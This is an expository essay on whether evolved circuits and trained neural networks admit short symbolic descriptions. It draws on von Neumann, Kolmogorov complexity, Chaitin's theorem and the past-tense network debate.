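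The long-run statistics are much easier to get right. If we write x as sin²θ, with θ between 0° and 90°, then 4x(1 − x) equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle (and folds it back into the range when it passes 90°). For almost every starting value, the angles end up spread evenly. Since x is below 0.25 when θ is below 30° and above 0.75 when θ is above 60°, in the long run a third of the values fall below 0.25, a third above 0.75 and a third in between. The two short runs already come close to this. In the twelve steps after the start, the first run has four values in each range, and the second has five low, three in the middle and four high.

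Even the statistics need some precision. If the computer rounds to two decimal places, the run that starts at 0.30 goes to 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.04, 0.15, 0.51, 1.00 and then 0, where it stays.

Von Neumann thought that turbulence called for a statistical approach. He said the important thing was to study large families of solutions that share only certain statistical traits, rather than to find the simplest solution. Turing made a related point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He said that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine, and compared it with a differential analyser, an analog computer that solves differential equations. But he argued that a digital computer could imitate the analyser's answers well enough to fool a questioner. Asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities.

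A second analog machine would be no better at following a chaotic original, because its noise would make it diverge too, usually sooner than a digital simulation with ten decimal places. Chaos limits prediction by any model that is not the very same device in the same state, so it gives analog models no special advantage. We do, however, have to say which kind of prediction we want. For a weather model or an adaptive robot, it may be enough to predict how often each outcome occurs, unless someone wants to know what the machine will do on a particular occasion.

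### Thompson's circuit

The other condition, that the equations are known, was not met in an experiment of the mid-1990s. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1997) used artificial evolution to design a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made up of a grid of small logic cells. Loading a string of bits onto the chip sets what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes input from. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid.

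The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and signal the answer by outputting either zero or five volts. Engineers have standard circuits for this. According to *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, from Christ's College, Cambridge, Thompson made the problem harder by allowing far fewer components than usual and no clock, the regular signal that normally tells a digital circuit when to move to its next state. One tone repeats every millisecond and the other every tenth of a millisecond, while a logic cell responds within a few billionths of a second. Without a clock, the circuit had to tell apart intervals far longer than the response time of its parts.

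A computer generated random strings of bits, loaded each one onto the chip and measured how well the circuit separated the tones. It then bred a new generation from the more successful strings, with random changes. Because the scores were measured on the real chip, evolution could exploit any physical property that helped, whether or not Thompson knew about it. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* reports that the chip had some sensitivity to the lower tone by about generation 650 and separated the two without fail after just over 4,000 generations.

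According to a passage from the same article, reproduced by the GitHub user sowbug (2012), the final circuit used only 37 of the 100 cells, most of them in tangled feedback loops. Five of these cells had no connection through which they could influence the output. Yet when Thompson disabled any one of the five, the circuit could no longer tell the tones apart. The same string of bits also failed to work reliably on other chips of the same type.

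Thompson had a complete wiring diagram, since the string of bits specified the function and connections of every cell. The diagram is accurate only if each cell is in state 0 or 1 and affects other cells only through the marked connections. Engineers ensure this with a clock, which gives every signal time to settle before anything reads it. Thompson had removed the clock, and his scoring did not reward circuits for behaving this way. In von Neumann's terms, the cells were all-or-none parts operating outside their normal conditions.

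A circuit diagram can leave out much of how the circuit behaves, as a ring of three NOT gates shows. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If each gate feeds the next and the third feeds the first, logic requires every signal to be its own opposite, which is impossible. In practice, the ring oscillates. If each gate takes one billionth of a second to respond, a full cycle takes six billionths. A ring with the same diagram but 10% slower gates, built on another chip, falls about 1,500 cycles behind within a tenth of a millisecond, the period of Thompson's higher tone.

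A fuller physical model would replace the 0s and 1s with voltages that change over time. It would include each cell's delay and the ways cells can affect one another without a marked connection, such as through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling between nearby wires. A researcher could then switch off one of these influences in the model and see whether the circuit stopped working, which might explain the role of the five cells. The model would need measurements from that particular chip, because small manufacturing differences can combine in unpredictable ways. The model might be too expensive or imprecise to be very useful, but in principle it would still be a set of equations.

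The experiment therefore counts against one kind of symbolic description, the logic diagram. The diagram fails much as the rule "x AND y" fails when its inputs can take values between 0 and 1. The experiment is poor evidence that the circuit cannot be described in symbols at all, and later analysis explained parts of the circuit's behaviour without a complete account of the physics.

### Training on the model or on the device

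Researchers now deliberately train physical devices in a similar way. A physical neural network uses light, electronics or mechanical vibration for some of the computation that an ordinary network does with arithmetic, usually in the hope of saving energy. Its designers have to choose whether to train it using a digital model of the device or the device itself.

Suppose a device multiplies its input by an adjustable weight w, and we want an output of 1 for an input of 1. In our digital model, the output is w, but the real device also multiplies it by 1.2. Training on the model sets w to 1, so the device outputs 1.2. With five such stages in a row, the final output is about 2.49.

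Now suppose we measure the real output each time and use the model only to decide which way to move w. Starting from w = 1, we measure 1.2, which is too high by 0.2, so we lower w by half of that, to 0.9. The next outputs are 1.08, 1.03 and 1.01. The weight approaches 0.833, the correct value for the device, although the model is still wrong.

In *Deep Physical Neural Networks Trained with Backpropagation* (2022), Wright, Onodera and colleagues used this method, which they call physics-aware training. The device does the forward calculation and a digital model estimates the gradient. One of their networks passed shaped laser pulses through a crystal five times to identify spoken vowels. When they trained it entirely on a digital model, the real device reached only about 40% accuracy, because the model's errors built up from one layer to the next. With physics-aware training, it reached 93%.

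They also trained three systems to recognise handwritten digits. An optical system with some digital layers scored 97%, an analog electronic circuit 93%, and a metal plate shaken by a loudspeaker 87%. The training method therefore works on very different devices, but the results don't show that these devices are better than ordinary computers, since a very simple digital classifier gets about 92% on the same task.

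*Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani, Scellier et al., *Nature*, 2025) compares this approach with others that need no digital model. Each has drawbacks, and the review concludes that none has yet matched the scale and performance of standard training on digital computers.

Training on a model can work if the model is good enough. In *Analog Optical Computer for AI Inference and Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues trained weights on a digital copy of their machine and then transferred them to the hardware, which classified images about as well as the copy did. Their machine repeatedly feeds its signals back until they settle, which makes it more tolerant of noise. The 40% in the vowel experiment therefore applies to one device and one model of it, and does not show a general barrier between analog machines and digital descriptions.

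### Mortal computation

The weight of 0.833 suits only the device it was trained on. A second device that multiplies everything by 0.9 instead of 1.2 would output 0.75 with the same weight. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers what this would mean for large networks in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). He calls ordinary software immortal because any suitable computer can run it after the original machine has broken. This requires precise, power-hungry hardware that behaves identically every time. Hinton proposes giving up that requirement so that a network could learn to use the peculiarities of cheap, slightly irregular hardware. Its weights would then be useless on any other hardware. He calls this "mortal computation" because what the system has learned dies with the hardware.

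The behaviour could still be preserved after the device stops working. Hinton suggests distillation, in which a new system learns to imitate the old one's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. The new system may behave in much the same way through a different internal process, so distillation can preserve the behaviour without explaining how the old system produced it.

Being hard to copy and being hard to describe are different properties. The single-weight device is mortal in Hinton's sense, but "it multiplies its input by w and then by 1.2" describes it completely. A commercial language model is hard to describe but easy to copy. Because it is digital, anyone who has its file of weights can run an exact copy on another computer, with no differences caused by noise, unmarked connections or manufacturing.

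Such a copy simulates the model's behaviour perfectly, and it is exactly as hard to explain as the original. The image recognisers that Lillicrap and Kording found hard to explain were ordinary digital networks. Epp makes a related point about brains, that even if we can describe a process in symbols, the process itself may not use them. Reproducing a behaviour on a computer shows only that the behaviour can be computed. Whether there is also a description short enough for a person to reason with depends on how the learned mechanism is organised, and that question is as open for digital machines as for analog ones.

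## Can a machine be its own simplest description?

A computer can copy a learned mechanism exactly without giving us a description short enough to reason with. In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann suggested that some very complex objects may have no such description because they are already their own simplest descriptions. He reached this idea through a theorem that seems to imply the opposite.

### The McCulloch and Pitts theorem

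McCulloch and Pitts studied networks of idealised neurons. In von Neumann's presentation, each neuron has a threshold of 1 or 2 and fires after a fixed delay if at least that many excitatory inputs, and no inhibitory inputs, are active. With two excitatory inputs, a threshold of 2 gives "x AND y", and 1 gives "x OR y".

More complicated rules need more neurons. For example, the rule "fire if exactly one of x and y is active" can be implemented with three. The first detects x without y, because x excites it and y inhibits it. The second has these connections reversed, so it detects y without x. The third has a threshold of 1 and fires if either of the others did. The network follows the wording of the rule almost clause by clause.

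A finite network can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words, although tasks that need unlimited memory also require an endless tape. Any finite network can also be described, since a list of its neurons and their connections is itself a description. Von Neumann concluded that describing a behaviour and realising it in a network are equally possible.

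The theorem also covers learning. In his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, von Neumann showed how to build a circuit that counts how often a pulse on input a comes before a pulse on input b. Once the count reaches 256, the circuit responds to b alone. This is a simple adaptive machine, much like Walter's CORA, and two sentences describe it completely. Von Neumann said that drawing such a circuit was no harder than writing the description.

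### From triangles to visual analogy

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can put a given behaviour into words. Von Neumann thought it would be "logical mysticism" to deny that each element of behaviour can be described on its own, but he was less sure that behaviour as a whole can be.

Von Neumann's example was recognising a triangle. Three straight lines that meet at three corners are easy to describe. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their sides, and triangles that are only a shaded area. Covering each kind makes the description longer, and a full catalogue might never have clear boundaries. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of what von Neumann called visual analogy, the general ability to see that two things are alike. He said there was no basis for judging whether defining visual analogy would take thousands of volumes, millions,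 or some impractical number.

The brain recognises visual analogies with a finite number of parts. In the Illinois lectures, von Neumann estimated that about a fifth of the brain, or some two billion neurons, does nothing but organise what we see. He proposed that the connection pattern of these neurons might be the simplest definition of visual analogy. Words can describe what a network does more briefly than its connections can in simple cases, but in very complex cases the connections might be the shorter description.

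A connection pattern is still a symbolic description, because someone could write it down as a list. The conjecture is that no much shorter description would be adequate. Von Neumann still called for a new, essentially logical theory of complex automata, although he expected logic to become more like neurology in the process. He also wanted the theory to count the steps in a calculation. In ordinary logic, it matters only whether the number of steps is finite, even if they would take longer than the lifetime of the stars.

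The triangle example is fairly weak evidence for the conjecture. People recognise triangles without knowing how they do it, and that may be why they fail to give a short definition.

### The appeal to Gödel

Von Neumann also claimed support from logic. He told his Illinois audience that, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, the description of an object belongs to a higher logical type than the object, and is therefore in some sense infinitely longer. He admitted that he was "twisting a logical theorem a little".

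Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures after von Neumann's death, could not work out which theorem von Neumann meant. He considered two, but both suggested the opposite of von Neumann's claim. One was a 1936 result that a stronger logical system can make some proofs enormously shorter. Burks wrote to Gödel and printed the reply.

Gödel guessed that von Neumann was thinking of the theorem that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. He agreed that, because of this theorem, describing what a mechanism does can require more abstract terms than describing how it is built. But he added that "this implies nothing as to the number of symbols necessary", and that the more abstract description might well be shorter.

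Gödel then suggested a better argument. Turing had proved that no machine can predict, for every machine, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, we could build a machine that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. A universal machine can imitate every other machine, so no finite procedure can answer every question about its behaviour. If a complete description has to answer all of them, it must be an infinite list of cases, even though the machine is finite. Gödel thought von Neumann might have seen this as the extreme case of something that already happens in finite machines.

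The argument does not apply directly to trained networks. A typical network produces each output in a known number of steps, so we can find out what it does with a given input by running it. Gödel's suggestion makes the conjecture more plausible by analogy, but none of his theorems implies it.

### Marr's two types of theory

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, drew a similar distinction for artificial intelligence. Marr (1977) wrote in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that a problem has a Type 1 theory if we can say what has to be computed, and why, separately from how a machine does it. His example is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. It has one mathematical definition and several methods of calculation, including a fast computer algorithm and an arrangement of lenses.

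A problem has only a Type 2 theory if its solution consists of many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Marr's candidate was protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape. At any moment only a few of the forces on the chain matter, but those few are decisive, and which ones matter changes as the chain folds. A simplified theory has to omit some forces, and any of them may be crucial at some stage. The most promising approach in 1977 was to simulate the folding on a computer with all the forces included.

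Marr warned that failure to find a clean theory does not show that none exists. A large, clumsy program may solve a problem while hiding a simple principle among hundreds of small programming decisions. He also warned against holding on to a clean theory for too long. Béla Julesz, for example, proposed that people tell textures apart by certain simple statistics of their brightness. The theory fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in those statistics and still look the same. Marr added that the two types are the ends of a spectrum.

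In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted the final shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from known structures instead of simulating the forces on the folding chain. It also used the sequences of related proteins, in which pairs of amino acids that touch tend to mutate together. Its success shows there is a shortcut from sequence to shape, which Marr's account gave little reason to expect.

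AlphaFold replaced one large set of interacting processes with another, consisting of tens of millions of weights, so it does not show that protein folding has a Type 1 theory. It predicts the chain's final structure but does not explain how the chain folds. By Marr's standard it is an excellent Type 2 result, because he thought the only possible virtue of such a program was that it worked.

### Measuring the shortest description

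Von Neumann's conjecture did not define "simplest" exactly. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently supplied an exact definition, as Bédard (2025) recounts in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops. The first billion digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input.

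The choice of programming language changes the result by at most a fixed amount. A program in one language will run in another if we add a translator, and the translator's length does not depend on the program. Rao (2025) proves this in *The Limits of AI Explainability*.

The conjecture that a machine is its own simplest description means that no program much shorter than the list of its connections or weights reproduces its behaviour. We have to choose how much shorter. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that a full list of a network's weights is not informative enough to count as an algorithm, and that an algorithm has to be more compact than its implementation by some chosen margin.

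Counting shows that almost all functions are close to being their own simplest descriptions. Ten inputs that can each be 0 or 1 have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A yes-or-no function assigns an answer to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. The number of programs shorter than 1,000 bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹⁹ = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1

Each program computes at most one of the functions, so fewer than one function in 2²⁴ (about 17 million) has a description shorter than 1,000 bits. For the rest, we can do little better than writing out all 1,024 answers.

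Even if some mistakes are allowed, short programs can describe only a tiny fraction of the functions. Suppose a description may give the wrong answer for up to 102 of the 1,024 combinations, or about 10%. There are fewer than 2⁴⁷⁹ ways to choose which ones it gets wrong, so each program covers fewer than 2⁴⁷⁹ functions. Together, all the programs shorter than 500 bits cover fewer than 2⁹⁷⁹ functions, which is less than one in 2⁴⁵.

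Rao proves that any explanation with a lower complexity than the model it explains must be wrong about some input. This follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, because an explanation that was right about every input would be a shorter program for the same function, and the model's complexity would be lower than we had supposed. The theorem does not establish whether the error matters, or whether a particular model has a high complexity.

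### Why learned functions are different

Training does not pick functions at random. If coin tosses had set a function's 1,024 outputs, a learner shown 900 of them could not expect to get more than half of the other 124 right. A network that does well on cases it was not trained on must therefore have learned a regularity, and a regularity allows a description shorter than the full table. For example, the rule "more than five of the ten inputs are 1" covers all 1,024 rows.

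*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) measures a network's description length in a notation in which repeated parts are written only once. It proves that when a network encodes a simple program, the program's length and number of variables control the network's description length. A network with many weights can therefore have a short description. The proof concerns networks constructed from a program, so it does not show that networks trained in the ordinary way are equally compressible.

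A description of a network's behaviour can be much shorter than a full table of inputs and outputs and still be very long. For images of 28 by 28 black or white pixels, the table would need 2⁷⁸⁴ entries, one for each possible image. Any network that fits on a computer is a minute fraction of that size, so good performance on new images doesn't tell us whether the weights can be compressed much further.

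Lillicrap and Kording doubt that symbolic descriptions can capture what networks with broad abilities learn, because so much of it is a collection of separate facts. They give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. No general principle implies these facts. In 2019 they reported that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not understand even the compressed versions.

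They also reject a popular comparison with physics, that a brain or a network could be summarised the way temperature and pressure describe a gas without mentioning single atoms. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of everything that has happened to it. This is a good reason to doubt that a few quantities could replace a whole network, but a short description of one part or one ability might still be possible.

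### What nobody can prove

A proof that a particular network has no description shorter than a given length would be useful, but a theorem Chaitin published in the early 1970s rules out such proofs above a certain length.

The theorem came from a paradox about numbers. Bédard points out that the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in nineteen syllables. Chaitin turned this paradox into a proof by replacing the vague notion of a description with a program.

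Suppose a formal system, such as standard set theory, proves only true statements. We write a program that goes through all the system's proofs one by one until it finds a proof that some particular object has a complexity above one million bits. The program then prints that object and stops. It has to contain the rules of the system, the instructions for the search and the number one million, which takes up only 20 bits. Suppose the whole program is 10,000 bits long. If it found such a proof, it would print an object of complexity above one million bits, yet the program would itself be a 10,000-bit description of that object. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

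The limit is rather low. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a rough upper estimate of 100,000 bits for most natural choices of system and language. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts it at a few thousand bits on typical machines, and contrasts this with the terabytes of information in the largest AI models. The string of results from a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000 bits, but set theory cannot prove this of that particular string.

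Chaitin concluded that a theory cannot prove that an object's complexity exceeds the theory's own by more than a constant. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports Panu Raatikainen's objection that this limit depends heavily on the choice of programming language. For any given theory, there is a language in which the limit is zero. The objection undermines the idea that the limit measures a theory's strength, but the theorem holds in every language.

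It is easier to show that a short description exists than to show that none does. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) explains that we can approximate an object's complexity from above by running all the shorter programs for a limited number of steps and checking whether any of them prints the object. Finding such a program shows that the object is not its own simplest description, but finding none may only mean that the search stopped too early. This gives Marr's warning about clean theories a mathematical counterpart. It also means that a single example could refute von Neumann's conjecture, taken literally, but nobody could prove it for a particular large machine.

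### The training recipe

Some networks are already counterexamples to the conjecture, because the recipe for training them is a simpler description than the network itself. The training code, the data, the random seed (the number from which the computer generates the starting weights) and the order of the arithmetic together determine a network exactly. The order matters because a computer rounds its results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

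The code in a recipe for training a network is usually short. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. But the training data can be much larger. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls the dataset the one "undeniably non-compact component" of such a recipe, and asks whether our description of vision must include all of ImageNet. The ImageNet photographs take up far more space than the weights of most networks trained on them, so a recipe that includes them is longer than most of those networks.

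AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needed no such data. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so its recipe consists of the rules of the game, the learning algorithm and a seed. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the algorithm are simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play better than any human. AlphaZero's network therefore takes up far more bits than its shortest description.

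But the recipe does not explain why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. Following it only reproduces the same weights, which still have to be examined. Finzi and colleagues similarly criticise the standard measures of information, by which AlphaZero learned almost nothing from its training.

Lillicrap and Kording think more highly of recipes. They argue that engineers understand the code well enough to change it and use it to solve new problems, which they cannot do with a bare list of weights. They recommend that neuroscientists, too, study how brains develop and learn instead of trying to decode the finished brain. A recipe shows how to make another network of the same kind, but how this network chooses its moves is a separate question.

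The same distinction applies to brains. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that human DNA holds at most six billion bits of information. Von Neumann estimated that the visual brain has about two billion neurons, and identifying one of them takes 31 bits. Even if each neuron had only one connection, a full list would need about 62 billion bits, roughly ten times the limit for the genome. Genes therefore cannot specify each connection. Von Neumann suspected that they contain only "general pointers, general cues", which would leave growth, experience and chance to determine the rest.

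### Descriptions that are quick to use

AlphaZero's recipe is a poor explanation partly because getting from the recipe to a move takes an enormous amount of computation. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and so has the same fault that von Neumann found in ordinary logic.

In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure called logical depth, the time that an object's shortest or nearly shortest programs take to produce it. A string of a million 1s is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because the shortest program contains the tosses themselves. A deep object has a short program that takes a long time to run. AlphaZero's network is deep if every program about as short as its training recipe also needs about as much computation. Nobody has ruled out an equally short program that produces the same weights quickly.

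A short description may also exist but be impractical to find. Cryptographers use generators that expand a short secret seed into a long string of bits. Anyone who has the seed can reproduce the string with a short, fast program. Without the seed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can distinguish the string from random bits.

Finzi and colleagues define information relative to an observer with limited time. Among programs that finish within a set time, they look for the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to record what it fails to predict. The length of that program, which they call epiplexity, measures how much structure the observer can use.

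By this measure, the most useful description can be longer than the shortest one. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Those rules are all an observer with unlimited time needs, but an observer without time to calculate every step does better to also learn which shapes emerge, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they behave when they meet. A good explanation of AlphaZero might likewise be longer than its recipe and much shorter than its weights.

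Finzi and colleagues prove only that, if certain cryptographic functions exist, the amount of this kind of structure can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data. They see far faster growth in some natural data.

In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the related idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method can find its state after many steps with much less work than running those steps. A process can be chaotic without being irreducible. The chaotic rule in the previous section doubles an angle at each step, so multiplying the starting angle by 2ⁿ gives the result of n steps at once, if we know the angle precisely enough. Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, in which the next colour of each cell in a row depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. He based his claim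 that irreducible processes are common mainly on computer experiments.

Training a large network may well be irreducible in its details, since the only known way to obtain the exact weights is to carry out the training. Even if this conjecture is true, it could still be possible to predict averages accurately, as with the chaotic rule. The conjecture also concerns only how the weights are produced, so the finished network could still be using a simple method.

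### Proofs about neural networks

Some proofs do apply to neural networks, but they cover only certain kinds of description. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) compares a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with other ways of specifying which strings of symbols are acceptable. These include temporal logic, whose formulas express statements such as "every b comes directly after an a", and finite automata, which are lists of states with rules for moving between them.

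For some behaviours, the shortest temporal formula is provably exponentially larger than the transformer, and the smallest automaton is doubly exponentially larger. The proof relies on a small transformer's ability to check very long counts, up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ. This is 65,536 for N = 4, about 4.3 billion for N = 5, and about 18 billion billion for N = 6. There is also provably no practical algorithm that can determine, for every transformer, whether it accepts at least one string.

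Translating a transformer into logical rules can therefore produce a far longer description. But Bergsträßer and colleagues designed these transformers by hand, and a person can describe the behaviour briefly by saying that the string counts upwards in binary. The languages they compared are also quite restricted. A general programming language can always express a transformer's behaviour in a program only slightly longer than the transformer, because the program can include the weights.

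Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, allow any kind of description. They prove that, apart from small terms,

average loss + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answers

with everything measured in bits. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the right answer. The explanation has to be completely faithful, in the sense that someone could calculate all the model's probabilities from it as precisely as they liked. (This is a narrower sense of "faithful" than a match with the internal process, although Suzuki and Wang note that the proof also works if the model's internal states count as part of its output.)

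The proof turns the explanation into a compression program. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one in 2²⁰⁰, someone who knows the model's probabilities can encode that answer in about 200 bits. The explanation and the 200-bit code together fully describe the answer, so their combined length cannot be less than the answer's complexity. If that complexity is 1,000 bits, the explanation must be at least about 800 bits long.

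Eight hundred bits is only about a hundred characters of text. For a single question, the bound never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, because an answer's complexity can't be much greater than the length of its text. If a model only answers yes or no, the bound requires almost no explanation. The bound is stronger if we treat a long list of questions as one input and all the answers as one output.

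Learned behaviour requires a long explanation only if no short program could do the task equally well. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that such a program would remove the difficulty, and that there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real task. They think no such program exists for language because computers generated text poorly until large language models arrived. This is a failure to find a simple theory, the kind of evidence Marr warned about. Suzuki and Wang's measure of complexity, like Kolmogorov's, also excludes running time.

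Nobody has proved that a large trained network lacks a description that is both short and quick to use. For some small networks, researchers have found such descriptions by working out the algorithms the networks had learned.

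## Do a network's learned regularities amount to rules?

The rule for regular English past tenses, "add -ed", is short and quick to use, and children appear to learn it. Children who have been saying "went" and "came" start to say "goed" and "comed", and return to the correct forms only gradually. They also apply the rule to invented words. If an experimenter persuades them that "rick" is an action, they say that someone "ricked" yesterday. Many linguists took this as evidence that children store the rule in their minds in a form they cannot put into words.

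In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland proposed that a mechanism can behave as a rule describes without containing the rule. They compared such a mechanism to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern forms when balls of wax press against one another. A rule can describe the pattern, but the rule is not written anywhere in the wax. To support their proposal, they trained a neural network on past tenses.

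### A network for past tenses

The network had 460 input units for the sound of a verb and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense, with a weight from every input to every output. Each unit stood for a feature of three neighbouring sounds. A unit for every possible triple would have been simpler, but 35 speech sounds make 42,875 triples, and connecting that many inputs to that many outputs would have taken nearly two billion weights. The learning rule was essentially Rosenblatt's. Each output unit fired with a probability that rose with its total input.

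Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, about four-fifths of them regular. The network learned the first ten, began to make errors like "goed" when the new verbs were added, and then slowly recovered. It also produced past tenses for verbs it had not been trained on, and made some of the stranger errors that children make, such as "wented".

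A smaller network in the same chapter, with eight inputs and eight outputs, makes it easier to see what happened. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8, which gives 18 patterns. The correct output keeps the first two units and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays as it is.

After 20 rounds of training on the exception and one regular pattern, the network got each output unit right almost 90% of the time. Ten rounds with all 18 patterns then made it treat the exception as regular. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it was nearly always right. It made these early errors because 17 of every 18 training cases pushed the weights towards the regular swap.

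The following weights, chosen here for simplicity, would let output unit 7 handle both the rule and the exception, if it fires when its total is above 0:

| Input unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −3 | 5 |

For the regular pattern 2-5-8, the total is −2 − 2 + 5 = 1, so the unit fires, as it should. For the exception, 1-4-7, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the unit fires again. For 1-5-7, the total is −3, so the unit stays off. The same weights work for all 18 patterns.

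The statement "fire if 8 is on, or if 1, 4 and 7 are all on" therefore predicts the unit's behaviour perfectly. But the weights do not store the rule and the exception separately, because the three weights that produce the exception also contribute to 13 of the 17 regular patterns. This matters if the unit fires probabilistically, as it does in the real network. The pattern 1-5-7, which resembles the exception, has a total of −3, while 2-5-7 has a total of −7, so the weights, unlike the rule, predict that the unit is more likely to fire wrongly for 1-5-7.

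### Pinker and Prince's objections

Two years later, Pinker and Prince examined the past-tense network closely in *On Language and Connectionism*. They called it a tour de force and praised its precision, but concluded that it failed at its task and that the evidence favoured rules. The network gave no clear correct answer for about a third of 72 regular verbs it had not been trained on, and it produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

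Some of their objections concern the coding of sounds. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" means straight and "algalgal" means ramrod straight. Both words contain the same triples of sounds, so the network could not tell them apart. Other objections concern what the network could learn. Such a network could learn to reverse a word, so that "pit" becomes "tip", about as easily as it could learn to copy one, although no known language forms past tenses this way.

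The network also had access only to sounds. "Break" and "brake" sound the same, but their past tenses are "broke" and "braked", so any answer it gave was wrong for one of them. A theory with words and rules can store "broke" with "break" and apply the regular rule to "brake".

Pinker and Prince also rejected the explanation of children's errors. The network started to overregularise when the proportion of regular verbs in its training set suddenly rose. In the records of children's speech they examined, that proportion did not jump before the errors began.

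Later networks avoided several of these faults. Researchers added layers of units between input and output, used better codes for sounds, enlarged the vocabulary gradually and sometimes included the meaning of the verb. In the 1990s, a program that learned explicit rules did better on unseen verbs than the existing networks, but a redesigned network later outperformed it. In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network that learned nearly all its verbs, including irregular ones. A year later, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that the network's answers for invented verbs matched people's much better in some training runs than in others, even though the runs differed only in their random starting weights.

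Better accuracy could not settle the argument, because Pinker and Prince had never claimed that networks were unable to learn the past tense. In a letter, Prince and Pinker (1988) told their opponents, "You can't have it both ways." They argued that a specific kind of network makes predictions about people that may be false, while a network general enough to learn anything explains nothing until someone says which rules it happens to implement.

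One way out of the dilemma is to find predictions that distinguish a rule from a network that has learned similar behaviour. McClelland and Patterson listed some in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. If children acquire a rule, they should start using the regular ending suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule separately. If they learn as a network does, the opposite should hold in each case. Researchers disagreed about what the data showed, and looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was not clear who had won.

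### Systematic thought

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, also writing in 1988, had a more general argument for symbols. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and believed it held throughout human thought. A symbol system explains it easily, because it represents both sentences by combining the same symbols for John, Mary and loving. If it can build one arrangement, it has everything it needs to build the other. A network might represent the two sentences by unrelated patterns of activity, so it could understand one without understanding the other.

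Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could behave systematically, but they thought it would either implement a symbol system, as a computer's circuits implement a program, or leave its systematicity unexplained. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A machine could understand all four by storing them as a list. But it could just as well have stored only three, so the list does not explain why every machine of this kind understands all four.

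Critics replied that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that a Turing machine can have separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, and still run a program that writes "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that this is possible, but point out that the programmer would have to add a special restriction. So symbol systems are systematic by default, but they don't have to be.

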